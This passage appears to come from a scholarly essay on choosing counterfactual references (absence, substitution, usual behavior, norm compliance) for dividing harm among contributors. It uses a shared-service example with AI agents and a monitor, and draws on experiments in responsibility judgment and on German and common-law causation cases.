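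This was a favorable test because the agents worked on separate parts of each question and the system merged their answers afterwards, so no agent could respond to another's absence. In a second experiment, with four more complex workflows, Jiang and colleagues planted false content in one agent's output at a time and measured how far the final score dropped. With medium or strong errors, ranking the agents by their shares gave much the same order as ranking them by the score drops, with an average correlation of 0.87. The correlation was 0.61 with weak errors, and 0.81 when they removed agents instead of planting errors.

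The Shapley formula still needs a reference, because it requires a value for B working without A and the record contains no such run. Jiang and colleagues supply that value with a rule that scores an item zero if the agents in a group don't provide enough support for it. This amounts to assuming that unsupported content would have been missing, so the reference is absence, with everyone else's behavior held fixed. In the medical example, B might have read the patient's record itself if A's summary had never arrived, but the calculation rules that out.

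They did check part of this assumption. For 160 supporting links, they deleted the supporting statements from what the next agent read and had that agent regenerate its message three times. The content that depended on those statements appeared in 96 percent of reruns with the original text and 2 percent of reruns with the support deleted. Rewording the text without deleting the support made no difference. By their criteria, 149 of the 160 links passed. So content usually does disappear from the next message when its support is deleted. But the check kept all other context fixed, so it doesn't show whether another agent would have supplied the content later. The check is also a removal experiment, so the evidence for the method comes from reruns, even though its users don't have to do them.

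The most instructive errors occurred when the fault was an omission. One scoring item deducted 9 points if the answer failed to oppose cannabinoid patches clearly. None of the three agents opposed them clearly, so each should have lost 3 points. Agent B had at least urged extreme caution, but allowed the patches as a last resort. The method assigned all 9 points to agent B because the other two had left no comparable wording to trace.

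### Doing nothing always earns a zero share

A better method might overcome the practical difficulty of missing text. Omissions are a deeper problem for the absence reference, because a contributor that did nothing has matched its reference and so receives a share of zero.

The monitor M could have prevented the whole loss of 20, yet its share is zero. It would still be zero if the service had lost 20,000. Deleting M doesn't change this, because a monitor that doesn't exist throttles nothing.

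Suppose M had made a partial effort and cut the traffic to 90, for a loss of 10. Its share would be −3.33, with 6.67 each for A and B, so the absence reference gives M credit for helping. If M had intervened and made things worse, it would have been charged for that too. Staying silent is the only conduct that can never lead to a charge. If whoever applies the shares rounds negative ones up to zero, which seems likely when the shares are bills, M gains nothing by helping and still risks a charge if its attempt makes things worse.

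Random action does give the silent monitor a positive share. Suppose that in the reference, A and B each send either 0 or 80 requests with equal probability, and M throttles half of the time. The expected loss under this reference is 10, which leaves 10 of the actual loss to divide. The shares are 3.33 for A, −4.17 for B and 10.83 for M. M now bears the most because throttling half of the time would have led to a lower expected loss than never throttling.

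M's share under random action depends on which actions the software lists for the monitor, though it may seem closer to the truth. If the list has ten actions and only one is throttling, a random monitor throttles a tenth of the time and M's share falls to 2.17, even though M's duty is the same. Random action therefore captures M's omission only to the extent that the list happens to make throttling likely.

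Assigning M zero has an advantage. The service's owner, the hosting company and any engineer with the right password could also have stopped the traffic, but did nothing. The absence reference assigns them zero too, without anyone having to list who was on duty. To assign M a share of the harm and the others none, we have to say what distinguishes M, which is that throttling was M's job. The absence reference can't supply that fact because it is about norms, which also seem to affect how people judge omissions.

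Inaction is most defensible as the reference when doing nothing is harmless and anyone can do it. A seller can decline to sell, and a firm can decline to join a cartel. Inaction is least defensible for contributors whose role is to act, such as monitors, lifeguards and surgeons halfway through an operation, and for agents that create danger by doing nothing, such as self-driving cars in moving traffic.

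### When someone else would have done it

Substitution means considering what would have happened if another contributor had been in the same role. People use this reasoning when they offer the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have."

Psychologists have considered both kinds of comparison. According to Gerstenberg and Lagnado's *Attributing Responsibility* (2013), Brewer proposed in 1977 that people judge responsibility by comparing the probability of the outcome with and without the cause. In 1983 Fincham and Jaspars added the probability that someone else would have acted in the same way. The more likely that is, the less responsible the person seems.

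Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, tested how replaceability affects judgments of responsibility in three experiments with 100 participants each. Half of the participants read about a carpenter, a blacksmith and a tailor who build a ship together in a village with other craftspeople who might have stepped in. The other half read about a machine that needs three gears of different colors, with spare gears available. The ship or machine was a success in every scenario, and participants rated each contributor's responsibility from 0 to 100.

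Wu and Gerstenberg's model computes the probability that at least one replacement would have been available:

$$\text{replaceability} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

Here n is the number of possible replacements and pᵢ is the chance that replacement i could have helped. The model predicts that responsibility falls as this probability rises.

The first experiment varied only the number of replacements, from none to three. Ratings fell as the number rose, and the first replacement made the biggest difference. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.99 for craftspeople and 0.96 for gears. It did better than a model that ignores replacements for 32 of the 50 participants who rated craftspeople and 37 of the 50 who rated gears. Some participants ignored replacements, and one explained that all three trades were needed, no matter how many replacements were available.

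The second experiment also varied how busy the replacements were. A craftsperson with four readily available replacements got an average rating of 63.3, compared with 69.5 for one with four busy replacements, so people considered the replacements' availability as well as their number. In the third experiment, Wu and Gerstenberg also varied how likely the actual contributor had been to help. Replaceability lowered the ratings again. Contributors that had been likely to help got somewhat higher ratings, but this effect was clear only for gears.

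In a 2025 corrigendum to *If not me, then who?*, Wu and Gerstenberg correct the paper's claim that they randomly assigned participants to craftspeople or gears. In each experiment, they assigned the first 50 participants to craftspeople and the next 50 to gears. This weakens comparisons between people and objects, but the main result should still hold because every participant rated contributors with different numbers of replacements.

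A substitution reference would discount responsibility far more steeply than these participants did. If a contributor caused a harm alone, and a replacement would have caused the same harm with probability q, the contributor's share of the harm is 1 − q. With four replacements, each available with probability 0.75 (the value that best fitted the ratings for available craftspeople), q is 0.996 and the contributor's share is 0.4 percent. The participants still gave such a craftsperson 63 out of 100. A rating is not a share of a fixed total, so we can't convert one into the other, but participants clearly thought that a replaceable craftsperson had contributed more than a negligible amount.

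These were also ratings of credit, not blame, though Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to work the same way. In their example, Alice asks one of three neighbors to water her plants while she is away, and he forgets. They predict that he will seem less responsible if the other two would have forgotten too, but they did not test this. They cite a 2013 experiment by Falk and Szech, in which more people were willing to have a mouse killed for money as part of a market trade than when they decided alone. In a market, a trader can reason that someone else would make the deal.

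The excuse leaves no harm to divide when every contributor can use it. Suppose ten dealers each sell a product that does 1 unit of harm, and each has a rival who would have made the same sale. Under the substitution reference, the harm would have been 10 anyway, so the attributable harm and every dealer's share are zero, and the people harmed have nobody to hold responsible.

Often, though, the excuse holds for each dealer individually but not for all of them together. Suppose only one rival is waiting. If any single dealer had stayed out, the rival would have stepped in and the harm would still have been 10. Each dealer can therefore truthfully say that quitting would have made no difference, and each dealer's difference reward is zero. But if all ten had stayed out, the rival could have replaced only one of them, and the harm would have been 1. The attributable harm is therefore 9, and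 by symmetry each dealer's Shapley share is 0.9. The Shapley value also accounts for cases where several dealers are missing at once, so one rival can't excuse all ten. Wu and Gerstenberg's model doesn't capture this, because it replaces one contributor at a time and assumes that the others still take part.

We also have to say who the substitute is. Wu and Gerstenberg mention baseball's Wins Above Replacement, which compares a player with one the team could plausibly have used instead, and the "reasonable person" whom jurors imagine in the defendant's place. If we replace A with another agent that has A's habits, the substitute also sends 60 requests, and A is responsible for none of them. If we replace A with a careful agent, the substitute keeps to the quota of 40, and A is responsible for the other 20. Choosing a substitute therefore means choosing a standard of conduct, which can be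 either typical or proper conduct.

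## Usual behavior as the reference

People often look for the cause of a bad outcome by comparing it with what typically happens. If a service runs smoothly on most days and fails on a Tuesday, they naturally ask what was different about Tuesday. In the shared-service example, the difference is that B sent 40 requests instead of its usual 20, so B's share is the entire loss under the usual-behavior reference.

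### Causes as departures from the normal

*Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986) gives a psychological account of such comparisons. An event brings remembered and imagined alternatives to mind, and it seems abnormal when alternatives unlike it come to mind easily. Someone who asks why the event happened wants to know why it happened instead of a more normal alternative.

They argue that a default value therefore cannot be a cause. They borrow an example from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, in which we would say that oxygen caused a fire only if we had some reason to consider the oxygen abnormal. Similarly, conduct that matches the reference in a harm game receives a share of zero.

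Kahneman and Miller describe an earlier experiment in which participants read about Mr. Jones, who died when a truck ran a red light and hit his car. In one version of the story, he left work at his regular time but took an unusual route. In the other, he left early and took his regular route. Participants completed the family's thought "If only ...", and over 80 percent of the answers that mentioned the time or the route changed whichever was unusual back to normal.

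The behavior people treat as normal is not always the most frequent. For example, people explain odd driving by saying that the driver is young, elderly or female, although such drivers are common. Kahneman and Miller suggest that people's default driver is a middle-aged man. Such defaults are hard to measure, so formal methods generally use frequencies instead.

### Averaging over past behavior

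Few contributors do the same thing every day, so a record of past behavior gives us many possible references. We can replace the single reference profile r with a probability distribution D over profiles and average the harm:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[H(a_S,\, R_{N \setminus S})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[H(R)\bigr]$$

R is a profile drawn from D, and 𝔼 is the average over all draws. In each draw, the contributors outside S do what they did on the day drawn. Merrick and Taly use the same formula to explain model predictions.

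The earlier example of B's quiet and busy days showed that averaging the harm and averaging the behavior can give different shares because of the capacity limit. Suppose B's usual 20 requests are an average, with B sending none on three days out of four and 80 on the fourth. A sends its usual 60, and M sends none.

| | B's requests | Total requests | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three days out of four | 0 | 60 | 0 |
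| One day out of four | 80 | 140 | 60 |
| Average over the days | 20 | 80 | 15 |
| B at its average | 20 | 80 | 0 |

At B's average traffic, the service would lose nothing, so B's share of the actual loss of 20 is 20. But the service loses 15 a day on average, so B's share is only 5 if we use the average harm as the reference. When each request above a threshold adds the same loss, the average harm is never lower than the harm at average traffic, so erratic habits can reduce a contributor's share.

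With other kinds of threshold, the difference can go the other way. Suppose the service lost a flat 20 whenever traffic passed 80, and B sent 100 requests on its busy days. B's average would be 25 requests, which would bring total traffic to 85 and cause a loss of 20. But the actual daily loss would average only 5.

We also have to decide whether to draw whole days from the record or draw each contributor's behavior separately. Suppose A and B each send 20 requests on half of all days and 60 on the other half. If we draw whole days, the usual loss averages 20 a day when their busy days coincide and zero when they alternate. If we draw A's and B's traffic separately, it averages 10 in both cases. Merrick and Taly compare methods that differ in this way. In their bicycle model, the average prediction was 151 rentals when they drew complete records and 141 when they drew each feature separately.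 For a prediction of 210, the amount to divide was therefore 59 or 69.

Another method draws the missing features only from records that match the features already in the coalition. Merrick and Taly show a problem with this method using a second version of the moving company's hiring program, which recommends every man and no women. Lifting ability doesn't affect the score, but all the good lifters in the applicant pool are men, so the method gives lifting ability and being male equal shares of 0.05. In a harm game, a harmless agent that happened to be active on B's busy days could get a share of the loss in the same way.

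### Whose habit, and in which circumstances?

Kahneman and Miller discuss a man with a stomach ulcer who gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips because she compares that day with his other days, while his doctor blames the ulcer because the doctor compares him with other people. They agree on the facts but answer different questions. Sytsma and Livengood, in *Two Types of Typicality*, call these two standards of comparison agent-level and population-level statistical norms, and report experiments on how each affects causal judgments.

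The circumstances matter too. Suppose the overload happened at the end of the month, when B always sends 40 requests, and suppose that other agents on the service typically send 40. With M silent throughout, the shares are:

| Reference for A and B | A's reference | B's reference | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own habit on all days | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Own habit at month-end | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
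| Habit of other agents | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

Each row is a reasonable reading of "usual behavior", but depending on the reading, the whole loss can be attributed to B, to A or to nobody. In the month-end row, there is no attributable harm because the service would have lost 20 anyway.

The record of past behavior does not determine how closely we should match the circumstances. Some matching seems fair, because we would not compare a surgeon's emergency operations with routine ones. But if we keep adding details, eventually the only matching day is the day of the incident. Everyone then did exactly what was usual in those circumstances, so all the shares are zero.

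Merrick and Taly found that the comparison group also matters with real loan data. A model predicted a default risk of 0.28 for one applicant, which was high enough for a rejection. Compared with all applicants, whose average risk was 0.14, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had a share of 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants, whose average was 0.05, the shares were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest share in both comparisons. Merrick and Taly prefer the comparison with accepted applicants, because rejected applicants want to know what set them apart from those who were accepted. Watson points out that a person with an average credit score may want to know why it isn't better, which a comparison with the average can't explain.

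### An agent's own policy as its habit

Difference rewards, the training method from the previous section, compare an agent's action with a fixed default. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, observe that a suitable default is often hard to choose. Their method, COMA, uses the agent's own policy instead, meaning the probabilities with which it currently picks each action. The agent's score is

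$$\text{Adv}_i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)\, Q\bigl(s, (a_{-i},\, a'_i)\bigr)$$

Here s is the state of the environment, and Q is a neural network's estimate of the reward the team will collect from then on. The policy πᵢ gives the probability that agent i takes each action a′ᵢ after its history hᵢ of observations and actions. The sum is the average of Q if agent i picked again from its policy while the others kept their actions, so the reference is the agent's usual behavior in that situation.

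Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, had already proposed a reward of the same form, called the aristocrat utility. It averages the group's score over the agent's possible actions, whereas clamping to an average action scores the group once, with the agent taking the average action. In the earlier bar example with four visitors every night, the agent that came on Monday raised the week's enjoyment by 0.03 compared with spreading its visit evenly over the seven nights, and by 0.05 compared with the average result of picking one night at random.

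COMA compares the result of an agent's action with the average result under that agent's own policy. This would be awkward in a harm game, because the more reliably an agent overloads the service, the less each overload counts against it. Suppose an agent sends 60 requests with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1, while B sends 40 and M sends none. The loss is 20 when the agent sends 60 and zero when it sends 40, so the average is 18. The agent is 2 units worse than its average when it sends 60 and 18 units better when it sends 40. Weighted by their probabilities, these differences cancel out, as they do for any policy. An agent that always overloads the service scores zero each time.

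As with the choice of clamp, this does not harm training. Foerster and colleagues prove that the baseline does not change the average direction of learning.

COMA's baseline sums over a finite list of actions, so it doesn't work for continuous actions such as a steering angle. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Teng and colleagues, 2021) extends the baseline to continuous actions and to teams whose members join or leave partway through a task. *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control* (Huang, 2026) instead draws a single default action at random from the agent's stored past actions.

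Huang tested this method, SAFE, on simulated cars that had to stay close together while avoiding oncoming vehicles. Early in training, two of the cars mostly steered almost straight ahead. After 100,000 training episodes, they had learned to avoid the obstacles by steering mostly left, and their default actions had shifted to match. With two controlled cars and one obstacle, the trained cars collided in 2.9 percent of runs, compared with 85.9 percent for COMA. However, COMA had to choose from five coarse maneuvers, so this comparison is weak evidence about the baseline.

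Huang also compared defaults in the continuous version, using three cars and two obstacles. A single stored action led to better results than an action of zero, the mean of 32 stored actions, or an average of the estimated results over many stored actions. Its advantage over the last option is puzzling, because averaging over more draws from the same store does not change the expected baseline. Each setting had three training runs, so the differences may be partly due to chance.

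SAFE draws the default without regard to the current situation, so a left turn that once avoided an obstacle can become the comparison on an empty stretch of road. This is tolerable in training, where such errors average out over many comparisons, but it would be a poor way to judge a single accident.

For an AI agent, an investigator may have a better option than searching old records. If the operator saved the agent's state before the incident, the investigator can run the agent from that point many times and count how often it takes each action. This measures the agent's usual behavior in exactly those circumstances, which is impossible with a person. An agent with a fault that appears in every run has a share of zero, because the fault is part of its usual behavior.

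### Habitual wrongdoing and unusual but permitted acts

Using usual behavior as the reference can excuse a habitual wrongdoer. A exceeds its quota every day and owes nothing, while B stays within its quota and owes the whole loss. Kahneman and Miller's own data suggest that people do not assign criticism this way. In their scenario, Mr. Jones almost never picks up hitchhikers and Mr. Smith often does, and each picks up a man who robs him. Of 138 respondents, 88 percent expected Jones to feel more regret, but 77 percent expected others to criticize Smith more. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports replicating the regret finding in a project with 684 participants. Kahneman and Miller's results link regret to the unusual act and criticism to the risky habit, and dividing harm is closer to assigning criticism.

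Habit seems to protect wrongdoers in some settings. Kahneman and Miller suggest that observers may treat an aggressor's behavior as fixed and think about what the victim could have done differently. They add that bullies have always known they are blamed less if they seem unable to change. Taking usual behavior as the reference makes this reduction in blame a rule.

B's position resembles that of the defendants in two experiments from Prentice and Koehler's *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making* (2003). Hundreds of mock jurors judged doctors and stockbrokers whose choices had turned out badly. The jurors blamed and punished defendants more for choosing a nontraditional treatment or portfolio than for choosing a traditional one with equally poor results. It made almost no difference whether the defendants had acted or left things as they were.

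People may have reasons for this tendency, which Prentice and Koehler call a bias. *I know what you did last summer (and how often)* found that people also assume an agent who acts unusually knows more about what its peers do. If jurors assume that B knew the service was nearly full, they have a reason to blame B that does not depend on habit alone.

Charging people for unusual acts would be less of a problem if they were also credited when those acts turned out well. Suppose the usual treatment fails 30 percent of the time, a new one fails 20 percent of the time, and each failure causes harm of 100. The average harm under the usual treatment is 30, so a doctor who uses the new treatment has a share of 70 after a failure and −30 after a success. These shares average −10 per patient, which correctly rewards the better treatment. But patients usually sue only after failures. If only the positive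 shares become bills, the doctor pays an average of 14 per patient for using the better treatment, while a doctor who uses the usual one pays nothing.

### Building a favorable baseline

A contributor can also change its habits to change its share. Suppose A used to send 40 requests a day and sent 60 only on the day of the overload. If B usually sends 20 and M sends nothing, the loss occurs only when both A and B send their extra traffic, so they owe 10 each. Once A has made 60 its habit, A owes nothing for the same incident and B owes 20.

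The change can be gradual. If the reference is a random day from the previous 30, each day A sends 60 instead of 40 lowers A's share by a third of a unit and raises B's by the same amount. A owes nothing for these days, because B sends only 20 and the total stays at 80. B can protect itself by sending 40 every day. Once A usually sends 60 and B usually sends 40, the service loses 20 a day and neither agent owes anything.

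An agent's traffic may grow without anyone planning it, and a reference based on recent behavior will grow with it. Kahneman and Miller describe a similar effect in how people judge one another. Once we have seen someone behave in a certain way, the same behavior seems more normal the next time.

One reply is to use only records from before the dispute, so that A can't benefit from changing its habits after the dispute begins. This does not help if A expected a dispute and changed its habits earlier, or if A has always sent 60. A new agent has no earlier record, and after a software update the old record may describe an agent that behaves differently. The choice of period can also decide the result, since A would prefer a month when it sent a lot and B would prefer one when A sent little.

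Another reply is to use the behavior of peers, which a single contributor can't easily change. In the earlier table, this moved the whole loss from B to A. But an operator that runs most of the agents on a service can change what is typical there, especially if the agents are copies of one model. Peers can also share a bad habit. If every agent on the service sent 60 requests, A would again owe nothing, even if 60 was clearly over the quota. Comparison with peers can also assign too much of the loss to a contributor with a good reason to be different, such as a hospital whose agent needs more capacity than a shop's.

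Using peer behavior as the reference gives a sensible result in the shared service because the other agents happen to send what the quota allows. If other monitors also throttle when they should, the peer reference is 40 for A, 40 for B and throttling for M. The shares are then 10, 0 and 10, the same as under norm compliance.

We could try to ensure this by removing forbidden conduct from the record before averaging. But A has sent 60 requests every day, so removing its violations leaves nothing to average. We would have to decide what A should have sent instead, and the obvious answer is its quota.

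## Compliance with a norm as the reference

People are negligent if they take less than due care, the level of care the law requires. Courts then routinely ask what would have happened if the negligent person had taken due care. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) contrasts this with asking what would have happened if the person had not engaged in the activity at all.

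Lando and Schweizer borrow an example in which due care requires a ten-foot wall around a cricket ground, but the owner builds a nine-foot wall. A ball flies over it at a height of more than ten feet and injures someone. Under the absence reference, the owner owes full damages because the injury would not have happened without the cricket ground. But the ball would have cleared a ten-foot wall too, so the owner owes nothing under the due-care reference. Lando and Schweizer report that legal scholars almost all agree that courts use the due-care reference.

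### The truck driver and the drunken cyclist

In 1957 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) considered the case of a truck driver who left too little room while overtaking a cyclist. The cyclist, who was drunk, fell under the truck and died. He might well have died in the same way if the driver had left enough room, because a drunk cyclist can swerve into a truck that passes at a proper distance. The court ruled that the driver was responsible for the death only if overtaking lawfully would have prevented it.

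Suppose we count the death as a harm of 1 and treat the driver as the only contributor. If the driver had not been on the road, the truck would not have hit the cyclist, so the driver's share is 1 under the absence reference. Under the norm-compliance reference, the driver's share is 0 if the cyclist would have died even had the driver overtaken lawfully.

German legal scholars still disagree about the case. Heinrich (2025), in a worksheet for law students, summarizes three positions:

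- The courts do not attribute a death to a negligent defendant if specific circumstances make it possible that the victim would have died anyway. Any doubt counts in the defendant's favor.
- Other scholars hold defendants responsible if they raised the danger well above the permitted level, unless they can prove that the victim would certainly have died anyway.
- A few scholars remove the defendant's act and put nothing in its place. They consider it a mistake to add lawful conduct that never happened.

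The last position is the absence reference. Heinrich objects that it would mean punishing people whose breach of duty did not increase the danger, or even reduced it. Its supporters reply that if supposedly lawful conduct would also have killed the victim, that conduct may not have been lawful. For example, a driver who can see that a cyclist is drunk may have a duty to stay behind. If so, the norm-compliance reference is also not overtaking, and the driver's share is 1 under both references.

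A harm game can also assign shares by probability, whereas a criminal court has to convict or acquit. If lawful overtaking would have killed the cyclist with probability 0.9, the driver's share is 0.1. In the same case, the courts' rule would lead to an acquittal and the second position to a conviction.

The cyclist can be a contributor too, with riding sober as his reference. Suppose that if he had been sober, overtaking him too closely would have killed him with probability 0.2, and overtaking him lawfully would have been safe. The driver adds 0.2 when arriving first and 0.1 when arriving second. The driver's share is the average of these, 0.15, and the cyclist's is 0.85. The driver's share was 0.1 when the driver was the only contributor, and it is higher now because the calculation includes the danger to a sober cyclist.

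Weak evidence can lead a court to change the reference. In an American example that Lando and Schweizer quote, a driver hits a pedestrian at 57 miles per hour in a 50 zone. He is liable only if driving at 50 would have prevented or reduced the injury. Lando and Schweizer suggest that if nobody can work out what would have happened at 50, a court might compare the accident with no driving at all instead. The Supreme Court of Canada allows an exception to the usual proof of causation in some cases with several wrongdoers, where the victim would not have been injured without the negligence of one or more of them.

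### Joint liability and incentives

Ferey and Dehez use the due-care comparison in their game for joint liability. They sometimes describe people outside a coalition as not participating, but in their conclusion they define the comparison as a world in which those people had not acted wrongfully, meaning they had not been negligent. A contributor who was not negligent therefore pays nothing, and the others divide only the harm beyond what non-negligent conduct would have caused.

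This subtraction can reduce liability, as it did in one of their cases, *Dillon*, an American case from 1932. A boy lost his balance on a high bridge beam, grabbed electric wires that a power company had negligently left exposed, and was electrocuted. If the wires had been safe, he would have fallen onto the rocks below, so the court limited the company's liability to what his prospects of life and health were worth once he had started to fall.

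Lando and Schweizer use the same kind of game to study incentives. In their example, two firms pollute a river. Either firm's pollution alone would kill 70 fish, and together the firms kill 100. Each fish is worth 1, and each firm could stop polluting at a cost of 49. If each firm pays only for the fish that its own care would have saved, it pays 30, so both firms prefer to keep polluting. If damages are instead divided by Shapley shares with due care as the reference, each firm pays 50, the average of 70 and 30, so both prefer to spend 49 on prevention.

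They prove that this works more generally when contributors act simultaneously and due care is the conduct that minimizes the total cost of precautions and harm. Contributors who comply pay nothing, and the negligent ones together pay for at least the extra harm.

### Omissions and permitted conduct

Under the norm-compliance reference, unlike the absence reference, someone who did nothing can receive a nonzero share, as the monitor M does. The service's owner and engineers also did nothing, but they had no duty to throttle traffic, so their conduct matches the reference and their shares are still zero.

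Criminal law draws a similar line by asking whether someone who failed to act had a special duty to prevent the harm. The BGH (2008) considered whether a garage employee had such a duty in a negligent killing case, where the danger came from technical defects in a vehicle under the employee's control. A passerby who noticed the same defects would not normally have a mechanic's duty to deal with them.

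The norm-compliance reference also clears contributors that kept to the rules, such as B.

Using compliance with a norm as the reference does not guarantee a positive share for everyone who broke a rule. Lando and Schweizer imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug that would kill the patient and a nurse who forgets to give it. The patient survives but suffers a setback from the lack of treatment. Suppose death counts as a harm of 10 and the setback as 1. The patient would have died if only the doctor had been negligent, and would have suffered the setback if only the nurse had been. The doctor's share is 5 and the nurse's is −4, even though the nurse neglected a duty. Lando and Schweizer do not allow negative liability, so the nurse would pay nothing, and they would cap the doctor's payment at 1, the patient's actual loss.

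### Choosing among acts that comply

Most norms allow more than one action. B's quota lets it send any number of requests from 0 to 40, so sending nothing complies too. As we saw earlier, setting B's reference to 0 gives A, B and M a share of 6.67 each. B would then be held responsible for 40 requests that its quota allowed.

When a norm permits more than one act, whoever chooses B's reference could assign B a share of the harm for permitted conduct and still describe the reference as norm compliance. We can prevent this by adding a rule that a compliant act is its own reference. If B complies by sending 40 requests, its reference is 40, and if it complies by sending 25, its reference is 25. Compliant contributors then always have a share of zero.

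The rule does not specify a reference for A, which broke its quota. The choice makes no difference in this example, because with B at 40, any reference for A from 0 to 40 keeps total traffic within capacity and leaves the shares at 10, 0 and 10. A natural general choice is the compliant act closest to what the contributor did, which keeps the activity and corrects only the violation. For A, that means sending 40 requests.

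It can be hard to say which act is closest when the possible precautions are of different kinds. Lando and Schweizer describe a case in which someone drowns in a pool that had neither a fence nor lifeguards. A fence would have prevented the drowning, but nobody can show that lifeguards would have. If hiring lifeguards was enough to satisfy the duty of care, the owner can choose them as the reference and avoid liability, but if we choose the fence, the owner is responsible for the death. One view in the legal debate they cite is that courts would accept the fence as the reference if it was worth its cost compared with no precaution, even if the law did not require one.

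Another difficulty arises when someone breaks several rules at once. In a case the BGH decided in 2012, a driver who was too drunk to drive hit a pedestrian in dark clothes who had crossed the road unexpectedly at night. The driver argued that a sober driver could not have avoided the collision either. The court instead compared him with an equally drunk driver going slowly enough for his condition.

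Critics object that driving drunk is a crime at any speed, so the court's alternative was not lawful. El-Ghazi, in *Die rechtmäßige Alternative zur Trunkenheitsfahrt* ("The Lawful Alternative to Drunk Driving"), defends the court. He identifies four possible breaches in such cases:

1. drinking when one can foresee driving afterwards
2. driving while unfit to drive
3. driving too fast for one's condition
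4. making a driving error just before the collision

El-Ghazi argues that each breach needs its own comparison. To find out whether the driver's speed contributed to the injury, we should correct the speed and leave everything else unchanged. The critics correct the drinking, which answers a different question. El-Ghazi adds that the court had not established that the drinking itself was a breach, since someone who plans to take a taxi home may drink. Imagining this driver sober could therefore mean replacing one lawful act with another.

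This works in a criminal trial, where one breach that led to the injury is enough for a conviction. A harm game needs a single reference for the driver, and the choice can change the result completely. If the reference is driving sober at the same speed, and he would still have hit the pedestrian just as hard, his share is zero. If the reference is driving drunk but slower, his share is whatever injury the lower speed would have prevented. If the reference corrects every breach, he stays off the road and his share is the entire injury.

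I think the reference should correct only the breaches that made the collision more likely or more serious, though this still requires a judgment about which ones did. Correcting every breach seems the most faithful reading of "compliance", but it would hold the driver responsible simply for being on the road, which the BGH has rejected as a sufficient basis.

### How the content of the norm moves the shares

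The shares depend on what the norm requires, even when everyone agrees on which act would have complied. The following table varies only the rules and keeps the conduct in the shared service the same. If a contributor complies, their reference behavior is what they actually did.

| What the rules require | A | B | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B send at most 40 each, M throttles | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A sends at most 40 and B at most 30, M throttles | 8.33 | 3.33 | 8.33 |
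| A sends at most 50 and B at most 30, M throttles | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A and B send at most 40 each, M alerts an engineer who responds half of the time | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| No quotas, M throttles | 0 | 0 | 20 |

When B's quota falls from 40 to 30, its 40 requests become a violation. If only A and M depart from their references, the loss is now 10 instead of 20, so B adds 10 when it joins them last. B is last in a third of the orders, so its share is 3.33. The shares of A and M fall by 1.67 each, although their own duties have not changed.

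This matters if one of the parties also writes the rules. Suppose the company that operates the service runs M and sets the quotas. It can reduce M's share of any later loss by giving B a lower quota, and the calculation is the same whether that quota is reasonable or spiteful. If the company gives B a quota of zero because B belongs to a competitor, all three shares are 6.67, and B bears a share of the loss for traffic that other customers may send freely.

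Missing rules have a similar effect. Without quotas, any number of requests is permitted, so M's neglect of its duty is the only violation and M bears the whole loss. If M has no duty either, there is no loss to divide. Regulated parties can therefore bear losses that unregulated parties helped to cause, which gives everyone a reason to resist taking on duties.

Norms can also conflict. Suppose A has promised a hospital to send 60 requests by noon, but A's quota is 40. If we give priority to the promise, A's share is zero and M's is 20. If we give priority to the quota, each has a share of 10. An AI agent's norms might include a user's instructions, an operator's policy and the developer's written rules for its behavior, which will sometimes conflict.

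Courts face these problems all the time, and they have the authority and procedures to disregard invalid rules, decide which duty takes priority, and ask what a reasonable person would have done where no specific rule exists. An investigator dividing a loss among AI agents may have neither. At a minimum, the investigator should record which rule was used for each contributor and who wrote it, because B can't challenge an unfair quota if the report only describes the reference as "compliant behavior".

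### When everyone complies and harm still occurs

In another example from Lando and Schweizer, two firms are each allowed to emit up to 10 units of pollution. Firm A emits 15 and firm B emits 25, and the harm is the square of their total emissions, or 1,600. If both had kept to their limits, the harm would still have been 400, so only the remaining 1,200 is attributable under the norm-compliance reference. By the Shapley formula, A's share is 300 and B's is 900.

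If both firms emit exactly 10, the harm is 400 and none of it is attributable to them. The law may have good reasons for permitting this. Lando and Schweizer define due care as the level at which the total cost of precautions and harm is lowest, so taking more care would cost more than it saved. But that does not settle who should bear the remaining 400, and with this reference it falls on the people who live with the pollution.

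One answer is strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm their activity causes even if they were careful. The natural reference is then abstaining from the activity, so each of the two compliant firms would pay 200. With their actual emissions of 15 and 25, they would pay 600 and 1,000. Under strict liability, the absence reference is not a mistake about causation, because the law requires those who engage in the activity to bear its costs. French law is similar. In a preface to the 2022 edition of Ferey and Dehez's article, Bruno Deffains explains that when several people are liable but none is at fault, they contribute according to their causal role, or equally if that can't be determined. A comparison with due care would not help measure that role, since everyone was already careful.

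Another answer is that obeying a specific rule does not always satisfy one's full duty. In the drunk-driving case, the BGH relied on a traffic rule that requires drivers to adapt their speed to their ability to perceive and react. A driver can break that rule while driving below the posted speed limit.

A similar duty could apply to the shared service. Suppose A and B each have a quota of 50 and send 50 requests, with no monitor on the service. The loss is 20, and both agents have complied with their quotas. If they could see that the service was filling up, we might say that each should have sent only 40, which gives each a 10 share of the loss. Or we might say that B should have sent only 30, because A had already sent its requests when B started, which gives B the whole loss.

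A duty to look beyond the rules has to be limited, or people could always find a violation after something has gone wrong. If contributors had a duty to prevent any harm they could, the norm-compliance reference would be the same as the best-action reference.

Sometimes the fault lies with whoever wrote the rules. If an operator gives two agents quotas of 50 each on a service that can handle only 80 requests, an overload is likely even if both obey. We can add the operator as a contributor, with quotas of 40 each as its reference. If both agents use whatever quota they receive, their policy is the same in either case, so their shares are zero and the operator's is 20.

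### Role responsibility and causal contribution

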